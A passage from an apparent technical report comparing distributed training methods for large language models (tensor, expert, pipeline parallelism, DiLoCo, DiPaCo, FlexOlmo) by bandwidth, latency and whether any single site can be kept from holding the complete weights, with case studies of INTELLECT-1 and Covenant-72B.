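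1. Site A holds the first column of the first matrix, (3, −1), and the first row of the second, (2, 0). It calculates 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, and then 1 × (2, 0) = (2, 0).
2. Site B holds the other column, (1, 1), and the other row, (1, 4). It calculates 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and then 3 × (1, 4) = (3, 12).
3. The sites add their partial results in an all-reduce, so both have (5, 12).

The sites can't skip the sum, because the output depends on both intermediate numbers and each site has only one. The next block needs the full sums because each column of its first matrix multiplies the whole input.

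Cutting the first matrix by columns avoids an extra all-reduce. If the sites cut it by rows, site A would get (3, 1) and site B would get (−2, 2), and they would have to add these before applying the function. Applying the function first would turn B's −2 into zero and give (3, 3) instead of (1, 3).

*Tesseract* (2021) gives the general matrix sizes. If the input has *a* tokens of width *b* and the layer's inner width is 2*c*, each of two sites holds a *b* × *c* matrix and a *c* × *b* matrix. Each site's partial result is *a* × *b*, as large as the complete output. Dividing a layer among more sites therefore shrinks each site's shard but not its partial result.

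*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a similar way to split attention. Each chip computes some of the heads, which are independent of one another, and holds the matching rows of the output matrix.

### Four all-reduces per layer

Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. The backward pass needs two more, because each site's columns yield only part of the gradient for the shared input. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the same count and notes that each all-reduce combines a full set of activations.

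A model with 80 layers, about as many as Llama 3 70B, needs 320 all-reduces for every micro-batch. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) reports delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds between data centres in different countries. At 50 milliseconds each, the 320 all-reduces would add 16 seconds to each micro-batch. If each training step processed 125 micro-batches one after another, the sites would wait 33 minutes per step, or 63 years over a million steps.

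Even if the sites overlapped this wait perfectly with work on other micro-batches, as in a pipeline, no step could finish in less than 16 seconds. The Streaming DiLoCo simulation assumed 4.9 seconds per step for a model with 100 billion weights, so the delay alone would make such a run more than three times as long. This makes tensor parallelism between continents impractical, and extra bandwidth would not shorten the delay. The method would also need a lot of bandwidth, because in an 80-layer model split between two sites, each site would send 320 times as much data per token as a pipeline sends across a border in one direction.

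Developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside one server. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, reports the advice to use tensor parallelism across no more chips than one server contains and pipeline parallelism between servers. *Canzona* (2026) also says engineers typically confine tensor parallelism to one machine. Palak and colleagues measured data and pipeline parallelism over links with artificial delays but considered tensor parallelism a poor candidate for long links. No published training run appears to have used it between distant sites.

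Tensor parallelism would otherwise be a good way to keep the complete weights from any one site. Each site would hold a slice of every large matrix but no complete layer, and all the sites would have to collude to assemble the model. But it has a weakness that a pipeline lacks. With two sites, each host can subtract its own partial result from the sum to recover the other's. It would then have both the input and the output of every piece it is missing, which could help it train replacements.

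### Synchronising less often

Two recent methods relax the synchronisation. One, *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025), combines only part of the activations, lets each chip keep its own version of the rest, and modifies the backward pass to match. This reduces the data sent, but over a long link the number of times chips must wait for each other matters more.

*Parallel Track Transformers* (2026) reduces the number of waits by replacing one wide transformer with several narrower ones, called tracks, which run side by side and synchronise only after every D layers. A model with L layers then has L/D synchronisation points in the forward pass instead of 2L. With 80 layers and D = 4, there are 20 instead of 160. If the backward pass also needs 20, the total wait at 50 milliseconds per synchronisation falls from 16 seconds to 2.

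Two seconds might be tolerable if the sites had other micro-batches to work on. But the method is meant to speed up running finished models, and it has not been shown to work for training between distant sites. The method also gives each site a more useful part of the model, because a track is a narrow transformer that runs through all the layers, whereas a slice of every matrix is not a model in its own right. A track trained alongside others would probably perform poorly alone, but it would give its holder a natural starting point for further training.

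### Routers and experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts are small feed-forward blocks that take the place of a single large one. Under expert parallelism, different sites hold different experts. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each participant runs attention on its own tokens and sends them away only for the experts. The forward pass through one layer goes as follows:

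1. Each site runs attention on its own tokens. A small matrix called the router then gives each token a score for every expert and selects the k experts with the highest scores.
2. In the first exchange, called dispatch, each site sends its tokens' activations to the sites that hold the selected experts.
3. Each site runs its experts on the tokens it has received.
4. In the second exchange, called combine, the results return to each token's home site, which adds them up, weighted by the router's scores.

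Both exchanges are all-to-all, meaning that every site may have data to send to every other, in amounts that depend on how the router assigns tokens. In the backward pass, gradients travel the same two routes in reverse, so a layer needs four exchanges, as in tensor parallelism. A model with experts in all 80 layers would again need 320 per micro-batch. The sites can't begin dispatch early, because the router can assign a token only after attention has processed it.

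### Traffic between experts

Suppose a site has T tokens of its own, the model has width d, and each number takes b bits. If a share s of the selected experts is at other sites, the site sends

T × k × s × d × b

bits in each exchange, provided that traffic is balanced between sites. With L such layers, it sends 4L times this amount over the forward and backward passes. If the experts are spread evenly over P sites and the router uses them equally, s is 1 − 1/P. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HybridEP*, derive the same share for an all-to-all exchange.

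For a real example, take the largest model trained from scratch by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*. It has 7.3 billion weights, 16 layers, a width of 2,048 and 32 experts per layer, of which each token uses four. They did not train it with expert parallelism between sites, but its dimensions show what that would take. With four sites, each would send

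4 × 16 × 4 × 0.75 × 2,048 ≈ 393,000

numbers for each of its own tokens. If each site processed 25,000 tokens per second, it would have to send 157 gigabits per second at 16 bits per number. A pipeline for the same model, with the same total of 100,000 tokens per second, would send 3.3 gigabits per second each way across a border.

A site can reduce this by sending a token only once to each remote site, however many of the token's experts are there. In this example, the average number of copies falls from three to about two. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a similar method for traffic between machines in a cluster, which raised training speed by about 15%. The same report says that communication dominates training time when the experts are spread over many devices, even without long links between them. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, also identifies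 the all-to-all exchanges as a bottleneck.

Yang and colleagues tried to make expert parallelism practical between data centres. They cite studies in which it took 50 to 90% of the time per training step when bandwidth was limited. Their system sends some of the experts to the tokens, which reduces traffic when an expert is smaller than the activations that would otherwise travel to it. Expert weights also compress better than activations, and a site can request them in advance. The system ran up to 5.6 times as fast as existing ones when bandwidth was limited.

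As with FSDP, this undermines weight denial, because a site can keep any weights it receives. Barring each site from ever receiving certain experts could make the system compatible with denial, but would reduce the savings.

A simpler solution is to split a mixture-of-experts model between layers and keep all of a layer's experts at one site. The all-to-all exchanges then stay within each site, and only ordinary pipeline traffic passes between sites, regardless of the number of experts.

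### The weights every site keeps

Expert parallelism usually divides only the experts. Every site keeps a copy of the attention weights, the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into activations and back) and the router, because it needs them to process its own tokens. The sites have to synchronise these copies as in data parallelism.

The published dimensions of Zhang and colleagues' 7.3-billion-weight model imply that experts make up about 88% of its weights. Each expert consists of three 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, so 32 experts in each of 16 layers come to 6.4 billion weights. Every site would hold the remaining 0.9 billion. Attention accounts for roughly 0.3 billion of these, the router for only a million, and embeddings for most of the rest.

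If the experts were divided among four sites, each site would hold 2.5 billion weights, or 34% of the model. With nine sites, each would hold 22%. Adding more sites would bring the share closer to 12%, but not below it.

Dividing the model by experts meets the definition of weight denial as long as every site lacks some experts. If each expert is at only one site, all the sites must collude to assemble the model. But each site holds a more complete part of the model than it would in a pipeline, where a site in the middle can neither take text as input nor produce it. A site with a quarter of the experts in every layer can turn text into predictions on its own if its host restricts the router to the local experts. The quality of those predictions would depend on how well the local experts work without the others.

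A developer could avoid this by keeping the attention weights at one site and the experts at others. But every token would then leave its home site in every layer, so the share s would rise to one.

### Hiding the wait

Researchers have tried several ways to keep sites from waiting for one another in every layer. The earliest of these designs, Learning@home, keeps the exchanges between machines but lets each machine do other work while it waits. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) presents the design, which is intended for volunteers with home computers. Each machine holds some experts and a router, and may have hundreds of batches in progress at once. An expert updates its weights whenever gradients arrive, without waiting for the rest of the model.

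In simulations, delays approaching 200 milliseconds barely reduced the number of batches processed per second. A test on three machines in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe, with an average latency of 92 milliseconds, gave similar results. Finding the right experts took 317 milliseconds in a network of 100 nodes and 764 milliseconds in one of 10,000.

As in an asynchronous pipeline, the gradients can be out of date. Ryabinin and Gusev argue that this matters less with experts, because two inputs often use different experts, in which case an update from one does not affect the other. In their experiments, longer delays slowed learning in every model, but less in those with many experts. The tests were tiny by current standards. One used handwritten digits, and another trained a language model with 256 experts on the small WikiText-2 dataset. They show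 that asynchronous training can hide latency, though hiding latency does not reduce the traffic. They are weak evidence of how well a large model would learn this way.

The experts stay where they are, so nothing has to be merged at the end. In the language model, each expert was a whole transformer layer, including attention, so the machines shared fewer weights than in ordinary expert parallelism. But Learning@home regularly saves the latest expert weights to a shared store so that a new machine can replace one that leaves. Any participant could collect the whole model from that store. A coalition would have to give each expert a designated backup site instead.

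### Training only some of the experts

SPES, the method that Zhang and colleagues used for their 7.3-billion-weight model, exchanges no tokens between machines. It splits only the training of the experts, although Epoch AI lists it among methods that split the experts themselves across machines. Each machine stores the full model but trains only its assigned experts and its copy of the shared weights, keeping the other experts frozen. After a number of steps, the machines average their shared weights, collect the newest version of each expert, and send the complete updated model to every machine.

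This saves memory and traffic. For the 7.3-billion-weight model, each of four machines uploaded 9.8 GB per round, compared with 28.6 GB for DiLoCo. In a test with a smaller model and 50 billion training tokens, SPES averaged 51.0 on eight benchmarks, while DiLoCo averaged 49.8 and centralised training 50.0. SPES averaged only 49.0 without mixing similar experts from different machines early in training.

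SPES does not prevent a site from holding the complete weights, and removing the frozen experts from each machine would not easily fix this. A machine uses those experts in the forward pass whenever the router selects them, so without local copies it would have to send the tokens routed to them to other machines, as in ordinary expert parallelism.

### Assigning whole documents

The all-to-all exchanges are needed because the router chooses experts for every token in every layer. *DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead chooses a path through the model once per document, before training on it. It divides a transformer into two levels of several layers each, with 16 alternative modules per level. Any first-level module can combine with any second-level module, which gives 256 possible paths, each a working language model with 150 million weights.

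A router assigns each document to a path based on its first 32 tokens. A worker can train its path alone because it has all the layers needed to process those documents. In the main experiments, workers whose paths share a module synchronise it with DiLoCo after 150 steps. The complete model never has to exist in one place, during training or in use.

The 256-path model nearly matched an ordinary model with 1.3 billion weights after the same number of steps, and took 45% less time. Stopping training early on some paths and choosing a new path every 64 tokens during testing closed the remaining gap. But all the paths trained in parallel, so by a rough count DiPaCo used 20 times as much computation as the ordinary model. In a fairer comparison, with the same computation for both methods, DiPaCo with 64 paths reached a perplexity of 13.4, while DiLoCo with 64 copies of a single path reached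 15.0.

DiPaCo can prevent any site from holding the complete weights, but the version tested would not have done so. Its software gave each training task to whichever worker was free, and some sets of 16 paths cover all 32 modules. A worker could therefore collect the whole model in as few as 16 tasks of a couple of minutes each, although the modules would come from different rounds. If each site instead trained one fixed path, at least 16 sites would have to collude to assemble the whole model.

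*No Need to Talk* (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2025) took this separation further with SmallTalk LM, which trains several language models with almost no communication between them. A small router picks one model for each text based on the text's opening words. No site needs the others' weights, but each site has a complete language model.

### Merging experts after training

FlexOlmo also lets participants train apart, but combines their experts into one model afterwards. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data:

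1. The developer trains an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on public data and gives it to every participant.
2. Each participant copies the model's feed-forward blocks to make a new expert. It trains this expert, together with the expert's own entry in the router, on private data. Everything from the public model stays frozen, so that experts trained separately will still work together.
3. The developer places all the experts side by side and joins their router entries. Some further training of the router on public data is optional.

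With seven such experts and the public one, the merged model has 37 billion weights. These sizes imply about 4.3 billion weights per expert and 2.7 billion shared weights. During training, each participant holds the whole public model and its own expert, about 11 billion weights in total, and exchanges nothing with the others until the merger.

The merged model scored an average of 52.4 on a broad set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Separate training seems to reduce quality only slightly in this setting, but the setting helps because each expert started from a model already trained on a trillion tokens and was trained on only 50 billion more. Most of the public model's training took place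 in one cluster, and every participant received its weights.

A participant's expert can also outperform the merged model on the subject it was trained on. A model trained separately on the mathematics data scored 53.1 on mathematics, while the merged model scored 48.5. Withholding the other experts would do little to stop a participant that wanted only mathematical ability.

Merging the experts would end weight denial if one site received them all. The participants could instead leave the experts where they are, but they would then have to send tokens between sites at every layer whenever they used the model.

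In general, the less these designs require sites to communicate, the more complete a model each site needs.

| Design | What a site holds during training | What the sites exchange or merge | Is one site's part a working model? | Weight denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert parallelism | All shared weights and some of the experts | Activations and gradients in every layer; gradients of shared weights | It can run with its own experts, at unknown quality | Yes, if every site always lacks some experts |
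| Learning@home | Some experts and a router | Activations and gradients in every layer; backups of experts | Only if it has an expert for every layer | No, because of the shared backups |
| SPES | The full model, of which it trains a part | New experts and shared weights after each round | Yes, the full model | No |
| DiPaCo | One path | Modules that several paths use | Yes, a small one | Yes, if each site keeps to a fixed path |
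| SmallTalk LM | One small language model | Almost nothing | Yes, a small one | Yes, for the mixture as a whole |
| FlexOlmo | The public model and one expert | Experts and router entries, once, after training | Yes | Yes, until one site gathers the experts |

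## The bandwidth and delay each method can bear

Published tests of these methods are hard to compare because they use different models, chips and links, so this section compares the methods using the same two example runs, one of INTELLECT-1's size and a larger one with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions. The traffic figures below are calculations from the two models' published settings, not measurements. They assume four sites with equal shares of the work, 16-bit activations and gradients, and 8-bit pseudo-gradients.

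### A run of INTELLECT-1's size

Jaghouar and colleagues trained INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens in 42 days, an average of 276,000 tokens per second. The model has 10 billion weights, 42 layers and a width of 4,096.

The traffic in ordinary data parallelism also depends on the batch size. INTELLECT-1's published batch of 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about a million tokens, appears to be the batch for each machine. Step 74,700 came about 80% of the way through training, so the run had about 93,000 steps and must have averaged almost 11 million tokens per step. At 276,000 tokens per second, a step of that size takes 39 seconds.

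With four sites, an all-reduce makes each site send 2(1 − 1/4) = 1.5 times the data it has to combine. The requirements are then:

- Ordinary data parallelism: 1.5 × 10 billion × 16 bits = 240 gigabits every 39 seconds, or 6.2 Gb/s from each site.
- DiLoCo, with an exchange after every 38 minutes of training as in the real run: 1.5 × 10 billion × 8 bits = 120 gigabits, or an average of 0.05 Gb/s from each site.
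- Pipeline: 276,000 × 4,096 × 16 bits = 18 Gb/s in each direction across each border. A site in the middle of the pipeline has two borders, so it sends 36 Gb/s in total.
- Tensor parallelism: four all-reduces in each of 42 layers make 168, and 1.5 × 168 × 18 Gb/s is about 4,550 Gb/s from each site.

Expert parallelism does not apply, because INTELLECT-1 has no experts.

The pipeline needs about three times the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism here, because the batch is well above N/d, which is 2.4 million tokens for this model. With a batch of only a million tokens, the sites would have to synchronise every 3.6 seconds, and data parallelism would need 66 Gb/s. Compressing the activations eightfold would reduce the bandwidth the pipeline needs to 2.3 Gb/s. Compressing them a hundredfold would reduce it to 0.18 Gb/s, though test results differ on how much this would harm the model.

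Speed tests by Aboudib and colleagues offer a check on the pipeline formula. Their uncompressed model, which also has a width of 4,096, trained at 7,530 tokens per second over 10 Gb/s links. The formula gives a required bandwidth of 0.49 Gb/s for that speed, which is consistent with their finding that compression made no difference on links of 0.8 Gb/s or more. On a 0.08 Gb/s link, the uncompressed model trained at only 609 tokens per second, about half of what the formula allows, probably because their simple schedule left the link idle part of the time. A real pipeline may therefore need up to twice the bandwidth the formula gives.

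### A run of DeepSeek-V3's size

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a much larger model, with 671 billion weights, 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 14.8 trillion training tokens. To train it in 60 days, four sites would together have to process 2.85 million tokens per second. At Epoch AI's figure of 63 million tokens per batch, each step would take 22 seconds.

- Ordinary data parallelism: 1.5 × 671 billion × 16 bits = 16,100 gigabits every 22 seconds, or 730 Gb/s from each site.
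- DiLoCo, with an exchange every 100 steps (37 minutes): 1.5 × 671 billion × 8 bits = 8,050 gigabits, or an average of 3.6 Gb/s.
- Pipeline: 2.85 million × 7,168 × 16 bits = 327 Gb/s in each direction across each border.
- Tensor parallelism: 1.5 × 4 × 61 × 327 Gb/s, or about 120,000 Gb/s from each site.
- Expert parallelism: 20,000 to 60,000 Gb/s from each site.

The range for expert parallelism depends on how many other sites each token has to visit. Each site starts with a quarter of the tokens and takes part in four exchanges per layer, so it sends ¼ × 4 × 61 × 327 ≈ 20,000 Gb/s for every remote site that an average token visits. There are three remote sites. (This slightly overstates the traffic, since the first few layers of DeepSeek-V3 have no experts.)

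DeepSeek-V3's router sends each token to at most four machines, to limit traffic inside the data centre. A developer could similarly limit the number of sites each token is sent to, and keep the traffic near the bottom of the range. However, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the limit on machines and relies on a new way of dividing the work to keep training efficient. Developers who train in one place have little reason to design routers that suit distant sites.

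All these figures are inversely proportional to the length of the run, so finishing in 30 days would double them. To keep any site from holding the complete weights, an uncompressed pipeline needs about 90 times the bandwidth of DiLoCo for the larger model and about 340 times for the smaller one.

### Home connections and the public internet

With DiLoCo, the smaller run would barely fit within a typical home upload speed, which Epoch AI puts at 0.06 Gb/s. A site would take 33 minutes to send its updates for every 38 minutes of training. Unless it trained and sent updates at the same time, as in Streaming DiLoCo, its chips would be idle almost half the time.

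A pipeline would not fit on home connections, because even with hundredfold compression, a site in the middle would have to send 0.36 Gb/s, six times the capacity of a home connection. Volunteers could instead share each stage among several homes, as SWARM allows, so that each home handles only some of the tokens. Without compression, each middle stage would need 600 homes for its upload traffic alone.

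Data centres have faster internet connections, but they are still not fast enough. The links between INTELLECT-1's machines carried at most 0.5 to 4 Gb/s. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that their private-network software slowed traffic between continents, so the physical routes may have been able to carry more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses 10 Gb/s as the speed of an enterprise connection.

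For the smaller run, an uncompressed pipeline needs 18 Gb/s at each border, so two enterprise connections might be enough if the routes between them could sustain full speed for six weeks. That would be difficult on the public internet, where INTELLECT-1's fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. With eightfold compression, the pipeline would fit on a single good connection. The larger run needs 327 Gb/s uncompressed, about 80 times what INTELLECT-1's best links carried, and 41 Gb/s with eightfold compression. It would need roughly hundredfold compression, to 3.3 Gb/s, to fit on an enterprise connection, and no one has shown that a model of this size would learn well with that much compression.

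### Leased fibre

An optical fibre carries many wavelengths, each a separate channel that a customer can lease without paying for the whole cable. Epoch AI assumes 800 Gb/s per channel and 64 channels per pair of fibres, for a total of 51,200 Gb/s. At that speed, each border would take up 41% of one channel in the larger pipeline and just over 2% in the smaller one.

This is modest traffic by data-centre standards. Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* reports that chips in different racks of Microsoft's newest AI sites communicate at 800 Gb/s, and chips in the same rack at 14,400 Gb/s (1.8 terabytes per second). One chip's connection to other racks could therefore carry all the traffic between two of the four sites in each direction.

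A careful developer would still lease more than one channel. The 327 Gb/s is an average, and DriveNets (2026), which sells networking systems for AI clusters, points out that training traffic tends to arrive in large synchronised bursts. In the CrossPipe simulation, a 512 Gb/s link still lengthened training of Llama 3 405B by 30%, which also suggests leaving a wide margin. A second channel on a different route would keep the run going if someone cut the first cable.

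Putting an ocean between the sites does not change this much. MAREA, a 6,600-kilometre cable between Virginia and Spain, has eight fibre pairs. Microsoft, which developed it with Facebook, initially estimated its capacity at 160,000 Gb/s, and Epoch AI now gives 200,000 Gb/s. The larger pipeline would use less than 0.2% of that 200,000 Gb/s.

### Dedicated networks between AI sites

The largest operators have begun to build private networks for training across sites, with far more capacity than these pipelines need. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that connects its AI data centres in those two places, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles apart. The company added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). (Fibre miles count every strand in a cable,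 so the routes are much shorter.)

Smaller firms can now buy such links too. DriveNets announced in July 2026 that its equipment had joined two data centres 52 miles apart at 111,200 Gb/s. This is the vendor's own figure, but even a hundredth would be enough for the larger pipeline. A month later, Casper (2026) reported in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* that the network operator Zayo would build more than 8,000 miles of new fibre routes. Nvidia will be an early customer, not an owner, and others can buy the remaining capacity. A coalition of governments could lease capacity on similar terms, at least within North America.

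Future models will need more bandwidth. Epoch AI imagines a 10-gigawatt run in which 23 American sites train a model of 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and need 6 million Gb/s between neighbours, because each exchange must finish in about a quarter of a second. Epoch AI estimates that the 4,800-kilometre network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

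A pipeline for that model would have to process 231 million tokens per second. If the model had a width of 50,000, about seven times DeepSeek-V3's, each border would carry 185,000 Gb/s in each direction. This is far below 6 million Gb/s, mainly because a pipeline can send data throughout the step instead of in one short burst. The traffic would fill about four fibre pairs on land, which is cheap for a project of this size, but it would fill nearly all of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. A coalition spanning an ocean would need its own cable or compression for runs on that scale.

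### Round-trip times

Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between its cloud regions, most recently for June 2025. The one-way delay is about half of each figure.

- Within a country or between neighbours: 70 to 74 milliseconds between the east and west coasts of the United States, but only 11 between southern England and central France.
- Across the Atlantic: 78 to 79 milliseconds between the eastern United States and southern England.
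- Across the Pacific: 100 milliseconds between the north-western United States and eastern Japan.

The comparison assumes that waiting for signals may add at most 5% to each step, the same allowance that Epoch AI makes for synchronisation. In the larger run, that is 1.1 seconds per step.

If its schedule gives the sites enough other work between crossings, a four-stage pipeline waits for only six crossings per step, three forward and three back. Each crossing can then take 180 milliseconds, more than three times the delay across the Pacific. Ordinary data parallelism also waits for six crossings per step if the four sites pass their gradients around a ring. DiLoCo waits for six crossings every 100 steps, so each could take 18 seconds.

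Tensor and expert parallelism both require at least 244 crossings between sites for every micro-batch, four for each of 61 layers. Even if the sites could perfectly overlap the waits of all their micro-batches, each crossing could take no more than 4.5 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel about 900 kilometres through fibre. If the sites processed 100 micro-batches one after another, they could be no more than 9 kilometres apart.

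Tensor parallelism and expert parallelism are physically possible between nearby sites. The link that DriveNets describes has a latency of 0.9 milliseconds, about the time light takes to make a round trip over 52 miles of fibre. At that distance, 244 crossings would take 0.11 seconds. With two sites instead of four, tensor parallelism would need 80,000 Gb/s and expert parallelism up to 40,000 Gb/s, both within the link's capacity. But sites this close are usually in the same country, where one government could seize both. A pipeline would also achieve weight denial between them with less than a hundredth of the traffic.

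A pipeline could even run through all nine founding members of the project Forethought proposes, with one stage in each. A sensible order would be New Zealand, Australia, South Korea, Japan, the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. The eight round-trip times between neighbours in Microsoft's data add up to about 450 milliseconds, and the longest, between Australia and South Korea, is 119 milliseconds. This delay would add 2% to each 22-second step, or 29 hours to the 60-day run. The batch would also need enough micro-batches to keep nine stages busy, and each of the eight routes would need about half a leased wavelength.

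### The methods compared

The public internet is too slow for an uncompressed pipeline for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, but leased fibre can handle one as an ordinary workload, even between continents. Groups that rely on the internet therefore have to choose between replicas and heavy compression. A few data centres that can lease wavelengths don't face that choice, and distance slows their training only slightly if they schedule the work well.

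The table uses the same assumptions as before, with four sites. For pipelines, it gives the traffic in each direction across one border, and for the other methods, the traffic each site sends. The delay is the longest one-way figure that keeps waiting below 5% in the larger run.

| Method | Smaller run, Gb/s | Larger run, Gb/s | Delay tolerated | Link class needed | Weight denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
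| Ordinary data parallelism | 6.2 | 730 | 180 ms | Smaller run: enterprise internet. Larger run: leased wavelengths | No |
| DiLoCo | 0.05 | 3.6 | 18 s | Smaller run: home broadband, barely. Larger run: enterprise internet | No |
| Pipeline, uncompressed | 18 | 327 | 180 ms | Leased wavelength | Yes |
| Pipeline, 8-fold compression | 2.3 | 41 | 180 ms | Smaller run: enterprise internet. Larger run: leased wavelength | Yes |
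| Pipeline, 100-fold compression | 0.18 | 3.3 | 180 ms | Enterprise internet (tests disagree on the loss of quality) | Yes |
| Tensor parallelism | 4,550 | 120,000 | 4.5 ms at best | Links inside a data centre, or a dedicated network between nearby sites | Yes |
| Expert parallelism | Not applicable | 20,000–60,000 | 4.5 ms at best | Links inside a data centre, or a dedicated network between nearby sites | Yes, if every site always lacks some experts |

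## What the cross-continent runs show

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are the best-known models trained over the internet by hosts on different continents. In both runs, every host had the complete weights. The company Pluralis has divided three models into pipeline stages and trained them over the internet, but in the best documented of these runs, Pluralis-8B, the company's own machines held every stage.

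### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in October and November 2024 across up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. The run started with four machines and grew to 14, each with eight H100 chips. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the machines.

Each machine trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. Then all the machines stopped to combine their updates with DiLoCo. The table gives Jaghouar and colleagues' reported results for different sets of machines. Model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into training the model.

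| Location of machines | Median time to synchronise | Share of time spent training | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without synchronisation | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The links between machines had maximum speeds of 0.5 to 4 Gb/s, and the synchronisation times imply that actual speeds were often lower. With 8-bit pseudo-gradients, each machine had to send 120 to 150 gigabits per exchange, depending on how many machines took part. An exchange that took 469 seconds therefore averaged about 0.3 Gb/s per machine, while exchanges within the United States averaged about 1.3 Gb/s.

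The finished model was roughly as good as conventionally trained models of its time. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 35.1% for Meta's LLaMA-7B, which was also trained on a trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 72.3%, compared with 78.2% for LLaMA-7B. The two models were trained on different data, so these scores are weak evidence of how much DiLoCo itself reduced the model's quality.

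Every machine held a replica of the model. A machine joining the run downloaded the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) from one already in it, while the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes. Prime Intellect later published the final weights and intermediate checkpoints, so it had no reason to keep the weights from the hosts.

### From INTELLECT-1 to a split model

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* presents the run as evidence that training large models is no longer confined to large corporations. That is a claim about who can supply the chips. Someone who wants to keep the weights from every host might be tempted to take it further:

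1. INTELLECT-1 trained a model with 10 billion weights across three continents, over ordinary internet links.
2. Its machines came from many independent suppliers.
3. Each supplier's machines held only a part of the model.
4. Even if they held all of it, dividing the model would have put no greater demands on the network.
5. Therefore distant hosts can train a model that none of them holds completely.

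The first two statements are true, although the 30 suppliers used at most eight data centres at a time.

The third is false. INTELLECT-1's sharding was between the eight chips inside each machine. The mistake is easy to make because Jaghouar and colleagues describe their system as a hybrid of DiLoCo and *fully sharded* data parallelism. If the sharding had been between suppliers, and no supplier had received the missing parts during training, the run would have directly demonstrated weight denial and the argument would be complete.

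The argument therefore depends on its claim about the network, which is also false. At INTELLECT-1's average speed, a site in the middle of an uncompressed four-stage pipeline would have to send 36 Gb/s, nine times the capacity of the run's best links and over 100 times what its machines achieved when they synchronised globally. Even with hundredfold compression, the site would have to send 0.36 Gb/s, slightly more than the machines achieved. Some routes may have had spare capacity, because the slowest link limits the speed of a ring all-reduce, but nobody tested them with pipeline traffic.

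The timing also differs. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates fewer than 1,000 times in about 93,000 steps, and each machine trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges without needing results from the others. In a pipeline, every site needs results from the others in every step, so if one link fails for a minute, the whole pipeline soon stops.

Leased fibre has ample capacity for a split model, even between continents. The evidence for this comes from calculations, simulated delays and tests over shorter distances, and INTELLECT-1 adds almost nothing to it.

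### Lost machines, unstable links and coordination

INTELLECT-1 is better evidence about the practical problems of training with distant partners. Each machine signaled every two seconds that it was still working, and the software removed any machine that sent no signal for six seconds. Training continued when individual machines left or failed, but when four of 12 machines disappeared at once, the team chose to restart from a checkpoint.

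Part of this resilience comes from the replicas. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that data parallelism suits a changing group of machines because every machine has the same model state and can take any place in the all-reduce. In a split model, only another machine that holds the same stage can replace a lost one. A coalition could therefore use these methods among several copies of one stage, but they would not help it survive the loss of a site that held the only copy of a stage.

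The run's links were also unreliable, and some global synchronisations took up to twice the median time. The software kept measuring the bandwidth between machines and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. A pipeline between fixed sites can't be rearranged as freely because its stages must run in order, though the operators can choose which site gets which stage before the run begins. They would also need spare capacity, because a slow link delays a pipeline immediately but delays a DiLoCo run only at the next exchange.

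Thirty suppliers worked together for 42 days, which is encouraging for any joint project. But they were volunteers training a model that everyone could download, and states that distrust one another would have much more to argue about.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run of the same kind, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without asking permission. At least 70 participants took part over the run. Up to 20 contributed to each update, and the average was 16.9.

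Each participant trained its own replica of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then uploaded compressed pseudo-gradients to cloud storage for all the others to download. A checking program tested whether contributions improved the model and chose which ones to include. SparseLoCo made the updates more than 146 times smaller, so synchronising took 70 seconds on connections limited to 0.5 Gb/s for downloads and 0.11 Gb/s for uploads. The chips were therefore training about 94.5% of the time, more than in INTELLECT-1's global configuration, even though the model was seven times as large.

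Covenant-72B's quality is also more impressive. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models also differ in their data and training recipes.

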